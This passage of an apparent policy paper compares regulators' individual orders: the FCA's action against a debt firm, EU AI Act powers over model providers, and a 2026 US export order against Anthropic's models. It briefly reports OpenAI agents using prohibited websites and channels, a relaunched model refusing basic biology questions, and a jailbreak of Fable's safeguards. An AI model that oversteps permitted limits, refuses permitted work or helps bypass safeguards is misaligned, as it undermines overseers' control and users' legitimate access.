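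Beauforce objected in writing on 16 December. Its most serious complaint was that the freeze was hurting the customers it was supposed to protect, because their creditors were not being paid and might add interest or begin enforcement. The FCA replied that it had expected some disruption but considered the risk to customers' money greater, and that it had offered to approve urgent payments for vulnerable customers. The only list of payments Beauforce submitted, in January, covered its own expenses and salaries. One item was a transfer of £632 earned from collecting commercial debts, an activity that needs no permission. Beauforce had been keeping this money in the same account as its customers' money, the kind of mixing the FCA had feared. The mixing also weakened Beauforce's separate complaint that the freeze had unfairly caught the unregulated side of its business.

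The company also argued that it had received no warning of the freeze, that the FCA should have waited for the Tribunal, and that lesser measures such as outside compliance oversight would have been enough. The FCA pointed to its September letter, the lack of a hearing date, and the five years in which Beauforce had not proposed a replacement for its disqualified manager. It upheld every requirement on 6 February 2026.

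Imposing the requirement was much quicker than cancellation, which was still unresolved 20 months after the FCA's first letter. But the FCA was slow to use its power to act at once. It had known about the disqualification for three years before it imposed anything, and it waited another two months after the company ignored its invitation.

Some of the requirements also worked better than others. The freeze did not depend on Beauforce's cooperation, because the FCA notified the company's bank on the day it took effect. Beauforce did have to act for customers to get their money back, and by February it had not asked the FCA to release any. The FCA had the expertise to know exactly what it wanted the company to do, but it could not get the money returned by order alone.

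### Formal and "voluntary" requirements

The FCA rarely has to go as far as it did with Beauforce. Its *Enforcement data* counts 13 own-initiative actions in the year to March 2026, 12 of which included a requirement. One action was against BeAccount, an electronic money company. The FCA used separate regulations for that industry to stop BeAccount from providing payment services, and the company did not challenge the order.

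| Requirements on companies | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed on the FCA's own initiative | 10 | 12 |
| Voluntary, agreed with help from the FCA's enforcement staff | 90 | 92 |
| All voluntary requirements | no figure published | 321 |

In 2025/26, companies voluntarily accepted about 27 requirements for every one that the FCA imposed. Section 55L lets the FCA impose a requirement when the company itself applies for one. In one case the FCA describes, an outside reviewer found that a company had weak controls against financial crime, and the company agreed to take on no new clients while it fixed them.

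The FCA does not publish how many companies agreed to requirements because they expected a formal order otherwise. Its guidance, as summarised in the Beauforce notice, is to seek agreement in most cases and to use its formal powers where it has serious concerns or where inaction could have serious consequences. Any company that negotiates with the FCA knows this, and Beauforce had notice that the FCA might use its own-initiative powers if the company did not do as it asked. The 92 requirements that enforcement staff helped to negotiate probably include most of the contentious ones, since that team often stays out of simpler cases, but using them to judge how much pressure the companies felt is still guesswork.

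Refusing can also have consequences. When the FCA found Beauforce unsuitable, it twice listed the company's failure to answer the September invitation. The FCA had plenty of other evidence, and a company that gave reasons for refusing would have been in a better position than one that said nothing. Still, a company's lawyers would probably advise it that refusing a "voluntary" requirement might count against it later.

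An agreed requirement is quicker for the regulator and less embarrassing for the company, but it leaves outsiders less to examine. Section 55Y applies only when the regulator acts on its own initiative, so a company that volunteers does not receive the formal statement of reasons or the invitation to object. The FCA normally publishes the restriction on its public register. Removing a requirement can be harder than agreeing to it, because the FCA may refuse an application to cancel if it thinks refusal is desirable to advance its objectives. The FCA may also tighten the requirement on its own initiative, in which case it must give the company full notice.

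Companies seldom contest formal requirements either. In 2025/26 three companies made representations about a first notice, and the FCA issued second notices in two of those cases. No company referred a supervisory notice to the Tribunal or asked it to suspend one, so Beauforce apparently let its 28 days pass, and judges had no occasion that year to decide when immediate action is "necessary". These figures could mean that the FCA acts only where its case is strong, or that a company that has just lost its income cannot afford to litigate.

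### What would carry over to AI developers

British regulators' power to impose requirements depends on financial companies needing permission to operate. Because a company has to apply for that permission, the FCA knows who it is and can demand its records, and it can back any requirement with the threat of cancelling the permission. In the year to March 2026 the FCA cancelled the authorisation of 1,264 companies, many of them in routine cases involving unpaid fees, missing returns or unused permissions. A frontier AI developer in California doesn't need this kind of permission.

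A legislature could copy the procedure without creating a licence. It would have to define which companies the regulator may give orders to, let the regulator demand information from them, and set a penalty for disobeying. But the regulator could no longer threaten to cancel a licence, and would lose much of the pressure that produces voluntary requirements.

As a partial substitute, an AI regulator could adapt the asset freeze by notifying the cloud provider that hosts a model, just as the FCA notifies a company's bank. The provider would have legal protection if it cut the model off and would be liable if it did not. This would be of little use against a developer that runs the model in its own data centres.

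Some of the threshold conditions would work well for frontier AI developers. The FCA could act on Beauforce's inability to supply basic records without having to prove that the company had lost customers' money. Similarly, a developer that repeatedly failed to hand over its containment tests could fail a condition of effective supervision, even if the regulator had not proved that the sandbox leaked.

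British rules forbid a debt-management company to hold customers' money until its bank has countersigned a letter about the account. Anyone can check whether such a letter exists, and Beauforce could not produce one. Technical conditions are harder to assess because there is no comparable standard yet for how secure a sandbox must be. Until there is, an AI regulator with the same grounds for imposing requirements as the British financial regulators would often have to rely on a requirement being "desirable", and a tribunal would have little to judge that decision against.

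The FCA handles hundreds of voluntary requirements a year, so its staff can compare cases and reuse wording that has worked. An American regulator would oversee only five to ten frontier developers, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate, and might go years between orders. It would also face better-funded resistance, because a large developer that stood to lose a product launch would have a strong reason to go to court. Britain's record of few disputes is therefore weak evidence of how the procedure would hold up in the United States.

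The PRA can also use its version of the power on the largest banks. Better Regulation's *Central counterparties and central securities depositories* records that since January 2024 the Bank of England has been able to use the section 55L power over clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial trades, and over securities depositories. There are few of these institutions, and the failure of one could disrupt the whole financial system, so they are a closer parallel to frontier developers than Beauforce is. However, this shows only that legislators were willing to grant such a power, and is little evidence of how well it works.

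Two features of the British scheme would fill gaps identified in earlier sections. First, a requirement can cover activities that need no permission, so the containment order could apply to a developer's private experiments as well as to the products it sells. Second, the FCA must publish the information about a notice that it considers appropriate, unless publication would be unfair to the company, harm consumers or endanger financial stability. Under the same rule, an AI regulator whose evidence is too sensitive to publish could publish the order and its general reasons while withholding the technical details.

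## What the European Commission can require of a model provider

The European Union already has a power over frontier AI that resembles the one the FCA used against Beauforce. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to make a company reduce the risks of a general-purpose AI model, restrict its availability or take it off the EU market. This power comes from the AI Act, an EU law that applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered. The Act calls these companies providers. They do not need a licence, so the Commission has no permission system like the one British regulators rely on.

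Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on these models, and the Commission exercises this power through its AI Office. National authorities police most other AI products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes this division as hybrid enforcement.

Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The risks that concern the Commission include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic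 risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American state statutes.

### From an alert to a request for measures

A warning from outside the Commission can start the process. The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, according to its page *AI scientific panel*. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and at least a simple majority of members must support it under Article 18 of the panel's rules (2025). The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to a guide to the Act from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

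The AI Office may decide to do nothing. It can also act on its own initiative, without an alert. Companies that build products on someone else's model (downstream providers) can also prompt it to act, through a complaints channel that the Commission announced on 31 July 2026.

The Commission usually asks for documents next. Under Article 91, it can demand the records that the Act requires providers to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether a provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

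The AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 if the documents are not enough to determine whether the provider is complying. It must first consult the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert, without having to request documents first.

In July 2026, the Commission set out how evaluations work in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The Commission may demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, including everything open to the provider's own employees and potentially more. It may also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Outside experts can do the work, but the Commission must first review any contracts they had with the provider over at least the previous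 12 months. The provider may object in writing to an expert who seems to lack independence. Evaluators with this much access could test the doubtful sandbox directly instead of relying on the company's description.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests information, access or changes. The dialogue is optional, but the European Commission has described informal technical discussions as its first tool, with formal powers reserved for cases where discussion is not enough.

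Finally, Article 93 lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure, where this is "necessary and appropriate":

| Measure | Condition attached to it |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None beyond the duties themselves |
| Mitigation of a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | None stated |

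The threshold for requiring mitigation is higher than suspicion but lower than proof. The concern must be "substantiated", which implies evidence, and that evidence has to come from an evaluation, so the Commission could not rely on worrying documents alone. But a "concern" is less than a finding that harm will occur, and the provider need not have broken any rule.

The compliance measure refers to Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, cooperation with the authorities and the appointment of a representative in the EU. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If a provider neglects its safety tests, the Commission can fine it for the breach, but it must evaluate the model before ordering mitigation, such as a better sandbox. Read literally, the rules do not require an evaluation before withdrawal, the most drastic measure. A provider facing withdrawal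 would argue that it cannot be "necessary" until milder measures have failed, and the general principle of proportionality in EU law would support that argument. The EU courts have not yet ruled on it.

The Commission's power to issue the containment order would depend on where the company sells the model. The Future of Life Institute's guide explains that the Act covers a provider only if it places its model on the EU market, alone or inside a product. Restriction, withdrawal and recall also make sense only if someone outside the company can get the model. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. That may include testing a model that the company later sells in Europe. It is less clear that the rules would cover an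 experimental model that never leaves a Californian laboratory, although such a model could still break into a European server. The FCA does not have this difficulty, because its requirements can extend to activities that need no permission.

### Commitments, hearings and how long a measure lasts

The provider of a systemic-risk model can often avoid a formal request by offering, during the structured dialogue, to reduce the risk in a particular way. The Commission may then adopt a decision that makes the offer binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action. The company in the example might promise to keep its model offline until an outside laboratory has tested the sandbox. The company would have a large say in the wording, and the Commission could enforce the promise without first proving its case.

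Such a promise is similar to a British "voluntary" requirement, and it is just as unclear how voluntary it is, since the Commission may request that the provider withdraw its model if it refuses. But the provider gains more than a British company does, because the Commission formally ends the matter in return.

The Act is less clear about what happens when a provider breaks a commitment. The procedural regulation lets the Commission reopen a closed case if the provider does not respect its commitments, the measures prove ineffective, the provider supplied misleading information, or the systemic risk changes significantly. The grounds for a fine do not specifically include breaking a commitment, though the Commission could probably treat the breach as an infringement of the Act.

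Article 94 gives providers the right to be heard before the authority takes a measure against them. It extends to them the protections that Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation gives businesses selling other products. The authority must state the exact grounds for its measure and give the business at least 10 working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the business as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

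The scheme requires review of a measure only when the Commission has skipped the hearing. Article 93 itself requires no review and sets no expiry date for measures. The Commission could include an end date in a request but doesn't have to. A provider that has withdrawn a model and later fixed it can ask to bring it back, but Article 93 neither requires an answer nor sets a deadline for one.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus" adopted in July 2026 to amend the AI Act, gave the AI Office new powers over certain AI systems, meaning finished products as distinct from the models inside them. When a company's commitments about one of these systems become binding, the AI Office may reopen the case "upon request" if the facts have materially changed. The EU legislature did not add the same words to Article 93.

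### Urgent orders

The procedural regulation also allows the Commission to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission may do this where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. The regulation sets no maximum duration for the order.

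This is the fastest route in the scheme, but it requires an apparent breach of the Act. If a provider had complied with the Act and its model still turned out dangerous, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead and rely on the emergency exception to the hearing requirement.

A provider might also challenge the interim power. The Commission made the regulation under Articles 92 and 101, which authorise it to set arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither article mentions interim measures, so a provider could argue that the Commission used a procedural regulation to give itself a new substantive power. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets the procedure for doing so urgently. The dispute would probably reach a court the first time the Commission used the interim power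 to keep a valuable product off the market.

### The fine for refusing

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider but does not expressly oblige the provider to comply. The obligation comes from Article 101, under which the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure. The Commission may also fine a provider for breaching the Act's rules on models, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, or refusing access for an evaluation.

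The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's maximum for the same company would be $1 million per violation.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can see the documents the findings cite and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. Trade secrets in the file normally go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. This period restarts whenever the Commission takes an investigative step, such as requesting information or inviting the provider to a structured dialogue, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

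The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. This power goes well beyond ordinary judicial review, but it applies only to the fine. To overturn the measure behind the fine, a provider has to ask the EU courts to annul it as unlawful, and may first have to show that a "request" has legal effects they can review. That is fairly easy to argue, because a provider that disobeys the request can be fined.

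A single fine may not be enough to make a rich company comply, because a provider earning more from a model than the likely fine could be tempted to keep selling it while the case went on. For the AI systems covered by the Omnibus, the AI Office can impose a penalty for each day of disobedience, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to calculate a fine, but it grants only a power to fine. Article 93 is directed only at providers, so the Commission cannot enlist the cloud company that hosts a model the way the FCA enlisted Beauforce's bank.

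### Designation and delegated acts

The Commission can adjust which providers bear the heavier duties in two ways. The first is by designating individual models. A provider whose model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. Under Article 52, the Commission may also designate a model that has not met the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel.

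The criteria for designation, listed in Recital 111 of the Act's explanatory preamble, include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Designation could cover a model like o1-mini, which was more capable than its training compute would suggest. It brings a model under general duties that already apply to others, so the Commission has discretion over who must comply but cannot tailor the duties to a particular model.

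A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months. The right is limited, because the Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess the model. Article 93 offers less to a provider whose model the Commission has had withdrawn.

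The Commission can also change the rules through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it drafts under authority granted by a statute. It can use one to change the compute threshold in Article 51 or the designation criteria. Unlike a designation, a delegated act changes the rule for the whole class of models. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block a delegated act by objecting, normally within three months. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have given a state agency similar control over compute thresholds.

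### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The procedural regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's page on the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Digital Policy Alert records a consultation on it in March and April. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU and 29 August was a Saturday.

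Mondaq reports that the Commission sent two sets of requests. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48 instead reports that more than 30 companies were asked about safety and security, and adds that Chinese companies were among them. The Commission has not named any of the recipients.

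The August requests were headed "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient because the new rules for AI systems allow a company to ignore a "simple" request. Article 91 has no such category for models, and it states that the provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. Mondaq therefore treats the requests as legally binding. Receiving one does not mean that a company has broken the law.

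The Commission became more outspoken after incidents in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, used websites and communication channels that the company's rules prohibited. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that providers should get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. The Commission would not discuss which versions of the models were available in the EU, although its power over them could depend on this.

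etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. In October it was still reviewing the companies' replies, and Virkkunen maintained that its existing tools were enough to deal with AI systems that get out of control. Mätzler reported in December that the AI Office had set up a whistleblower tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Commission has shown that it will ask companies questions, but none of these accounts mentions a measure under Article 93 or a fine under Article 101.

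### Objections from companies and from campaigners

Companies have objected mainly to uncertainty and cost. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations, including those on general-purpose models, for two years. Later that month Meta refused to sign the code of practice, a voluntary document detailing how providers can meet their duties. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code.

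The legislature accepted part of the complaint. The Omnibus acknowledges that compliance has been more burdensome than expected, partly because technical standards were late, and it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the Commission's powers over models. The objection about uncertainty still has some force for those powers, because the Act does not define how serious a "serious and substantiated concern" must be, and the procedural regulation's detailed safeguards mostly protect providers facing a fine rather than a withdrawal.

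Help Net Security expects the new powers to add to the tension between large American AI companies and a Commission that promotes European "tech sovereignty". Most frontier developers are American, so a withdrawal would probably hit an American company and might help a European rival. Suspicion of favouritism is harder to dispel because the Commission investigates the provider, decides on the measure and sets the fine. The Commission sensibly began by sending requests to many companies, some of them Chinese, but this does not show much about how it would choose a target for an Article 93 measure.

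Campaigners worry more that the Commission will do too little. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code of practice, and to show them "increased trust". This saves effort, and the Commission also considers commitments under the code when it sets a fine. But a company that follows the code can still pose a risk that the code's drafters did not foresee. Individual requirements are meant to handle such risks. The institute therefore thinks that alerts and complaints from outsiders may prove important.

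Members of the public have no clear way to make such a complaint about a model. The channel that opened in July is for companies that build on a model. Anyone may complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act. The institute suggests that the authority could then ask the Commission to act, but accepts that this reading is unconfirmed. The AI Office also needs enough staff to follow up what it receives. The Omnibus requires the EU to give it "adequate resources", but it names no sum, and the funding is subject to the usual budget negotiations.

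## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

The US export-control order against Anthropic is the clearest case of a government imposing, varying and revoking a requirement on one frontier AI developer. The European Commission has so far only threatened to impose such a requirement. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export law to order Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick relaxed the order two weeks later and lifted it on 30 June.

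### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had safeguards that blocked many requests related to cybersecurity, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Mythos had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a more limited group of users, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic released Fable worldwide on 9 June.

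Lutnick's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a licence before any "foreign person" could use either model, meaning anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, wherever they live. This included some of Anthropic's own employees. The requirement was to last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard.

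*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Under the order's terms, Americans could have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

Talks began over the weekend, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on the Monday. Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, later met Lutnick (Fortune, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). This variation let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use the model again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but left the restrictions on Fable in place.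 Lutnick also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*).

The version with fewer safeguards became available again first, even though the reported problem was a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. This was probably because officials could approve a list of organisations one by one, but not members of the general public.

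Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. His letter listed three commitments from Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. According to Spencer Fane's summary of Anthropic's announcement, the company had trained a new classifier (a program that screens requests) that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government access to frontier models before release, computing capacity for joint research, and rapid warning of new ways round its safeguards.

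The commitments have no separate penalty, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. A British company that agrees to a "voluntary" requirement knows its wording, whereas the detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed. If Commerce said Anthropic had broken one, outsiders would therefore have little to check that claim against.

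### How an "is informed" letter works

American export controls mostly work through published rules that specify, for every company, which goods and technologies need a licence for which destinations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can instead send one company a confidential "is informed" letter, notifying it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter imposes an individual requirement in the form of a licensing rule.

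Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, allows such a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user or be put to military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

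A company that receives a letter can apply for a licence, and Lutnick explained how. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve an "is informed" letter, according to Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs the bureau. Imposing the requirement therefore takes less agreement within the government than granting a licence.

The rule depends on a finding of unacceptable risk, but Lutnick evidently did not think it required him to explain that finding to Anthropic. The routes of appeal are also weak. Under Part 756 of the regulations, a company can ask the Under Secretary to reconsider an administrative action, but the Under Secretary's own superior had signed this letter. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the judicial review provisions that companies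 normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still sue, but it has to argue that the government breached the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers.

The second argument looks fairly strong here, because it is doubtful that using an AI model over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user receives answers and never sees the model's code, design or weights. Three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote access to cloud software as something other than an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access,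 which suggests that the bill's supporters think the bureau lacks that power.

Commerce could reply that a model reveals more than ordinary software does, because a rival can ask it huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this is unlikely to persuade a court, because a skilled engineer can also reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, and the regulations expressly do not count sharing that version as a deemed export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they explained how to make a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and named no such item.

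Legion Legaltech, a customer that used Fable and had employees in Canada, took these arguments to court before Anthropic did. It sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with no live dispute to decide. A short order can therefore do considerable commercial damage without a court ruling on whether it was lawful.

### What the government said and what Anthropic inferred

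The letter of 12 June gave no reason for the restrictions beyond the legal provisions it cited. In the first days, the public heard about the cause from Anthropic and press reports. Anthropic wrote that it understood the government to believe someone had found a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Officials had described the evidence to the company only verbally. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed, but did not know, was the basis of the order.

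Later accounts attribute that report to researchers at Amazon, but they differ on how serious it was. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a small number of minor flaws that were already known. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, describes a concern about finding previously unknown flaws and writing working attack code. Spencer Fane says that the researchers found flaws and wrote code to demonstrate how to exploit them, and that Anthropic's tests showed less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Their support gives Anthropic's position some added weight, since the company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but they had not seen any other evidence the government may have had.

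The government gave a fuller defence in July, when Kessler appeared before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. S&P Global (2026) reported him as saying that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

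Kessler's answer leaves out what the evaluation found. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked for this on 18 June, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They wanted to know whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. Kessler has since said the order did not go through an interagency review and did not need one.

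### Trigger, reasons, hearing, end date and review

British financial regulators can also stop a company's business on the day they write to it, so their procedure is a fair comparison.

| Feature | Order against Anthropic | British own-initiative requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trigger | Legal provisions cited, no facts given | One of three statutory grounds, applied to the company |
| Reasons | None in the letter | Written reasons in the notice |
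| Hearing | Talks after the order took effect, with no set procedure | Right to object in writing, afterwards if the case is urgent |
| End date | None | Optional |
| Review | Reconsideration inside the Commerce Department, limited access to the courts | Independent tribunal that can consider new evidence |

The order's weakest point is how poorly it explained its reasons. Beauforce, the debt-management company whose business the FCA stopped, could answer each allegation because it had them all in writing. Anthropic had to guess what the government was worried about and respond to that. The lack of an end date is less unusual, since the FCA set none for Beauforce either, but an open-ended order is harder to accept when the company does not know what it must do to have the order lifted.

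It is unclear whether Anthropic had any warning. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. If officials made those requests before 12 June, the order surprised the company less than its public statement implied, and the government had tried a milder approach first. Still, an informal request gives a company less to respond to than a written notice.

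### Whether the order was justified

The best defence of the order is that the government had to act quickly. Fable had been available worldwide for three days, and anyone who knew the technique could use it at once. A published rule would have taken months, and a formal hearing would have given attackers more time. The government may also have had intelligence about a foreign military that it could not reveal without exposing its source, which would explain the missing reasons and the otherwise puzzling choice of a military-intelligence rule. Mayer Brown criticises the order's legal basis but accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave the finding of risk some factual support. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, strongly opposes the administration's approach, but its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the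 action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The order also proved reversible, and it produced a specific improvement in the safeguards within three weeks. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but argues that it should do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

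Anthropic's main objection was that the order was disproportionate because it recalled a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness in the model's safeguards. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so applying the same standard to all developers would halt new releases across the industry. It added that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

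Much depends on how much danger Fable added to what was already there. In the earlier comparison of expected harm with cost, *p* × *H* > *C*, the probability *p* therefore has to be the increase due to Fable. If the chance of a serious attack was *p*₀ with only the other available models and *p*₁ with Fable as well, the order was worth making when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H* > *C*.

If, as Anthropic claimed, other models could do the same work, then *p*₁ and *p*₀ were almost equal and the order achieved little, however terrible the attack. The government could answer that *H* was so large that even a small difference justified the order. For example, if the possible harm was $10 billion and the order cost $100 million, the order was justified only if Fable raised the probability of an attack by more than one percentage point. *C* must also include the loss to defenders, who were using the same models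 to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

The remedy gives some support to Anthropic's side. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the relaunched Fable blocks more cybersecurity requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could reproduce the Amazon result. If that is right, the new safeguard did little to reduce the danger; otherwise, the government had better grounds for the order than Anthropic admitted. Users also complained that Fable now refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding.

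Secrecy is a weaker defence than urgency. It can justify keeping evidence from the public, but officials could still have shown it to a judge, or to Anthropic staff with security clearance. Urgency does not explain why the order had no date for reconsideration. Lutnick could have stopped access on 12 June and committed to giving reasons within a few days.

The order was also poorly matched to the danger. An export control restricts foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal with the same jailbreak could still have used Fable. Such a control lets officials withhold permission but not order better safeguards, so they had to negotiate for the safeguards, using the ban as leverage. Mayer Brown suggests that in future Commerce could instead identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary control on any model that has them.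 At the July hearing, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order that was meant to make such confrontations unnecessary. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. National security agencies build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes how a developer may then ask whether its unreleased model qualifies as a "covered frontier model". According to National Law Review, the Director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose the trusted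 partners who will get it early.

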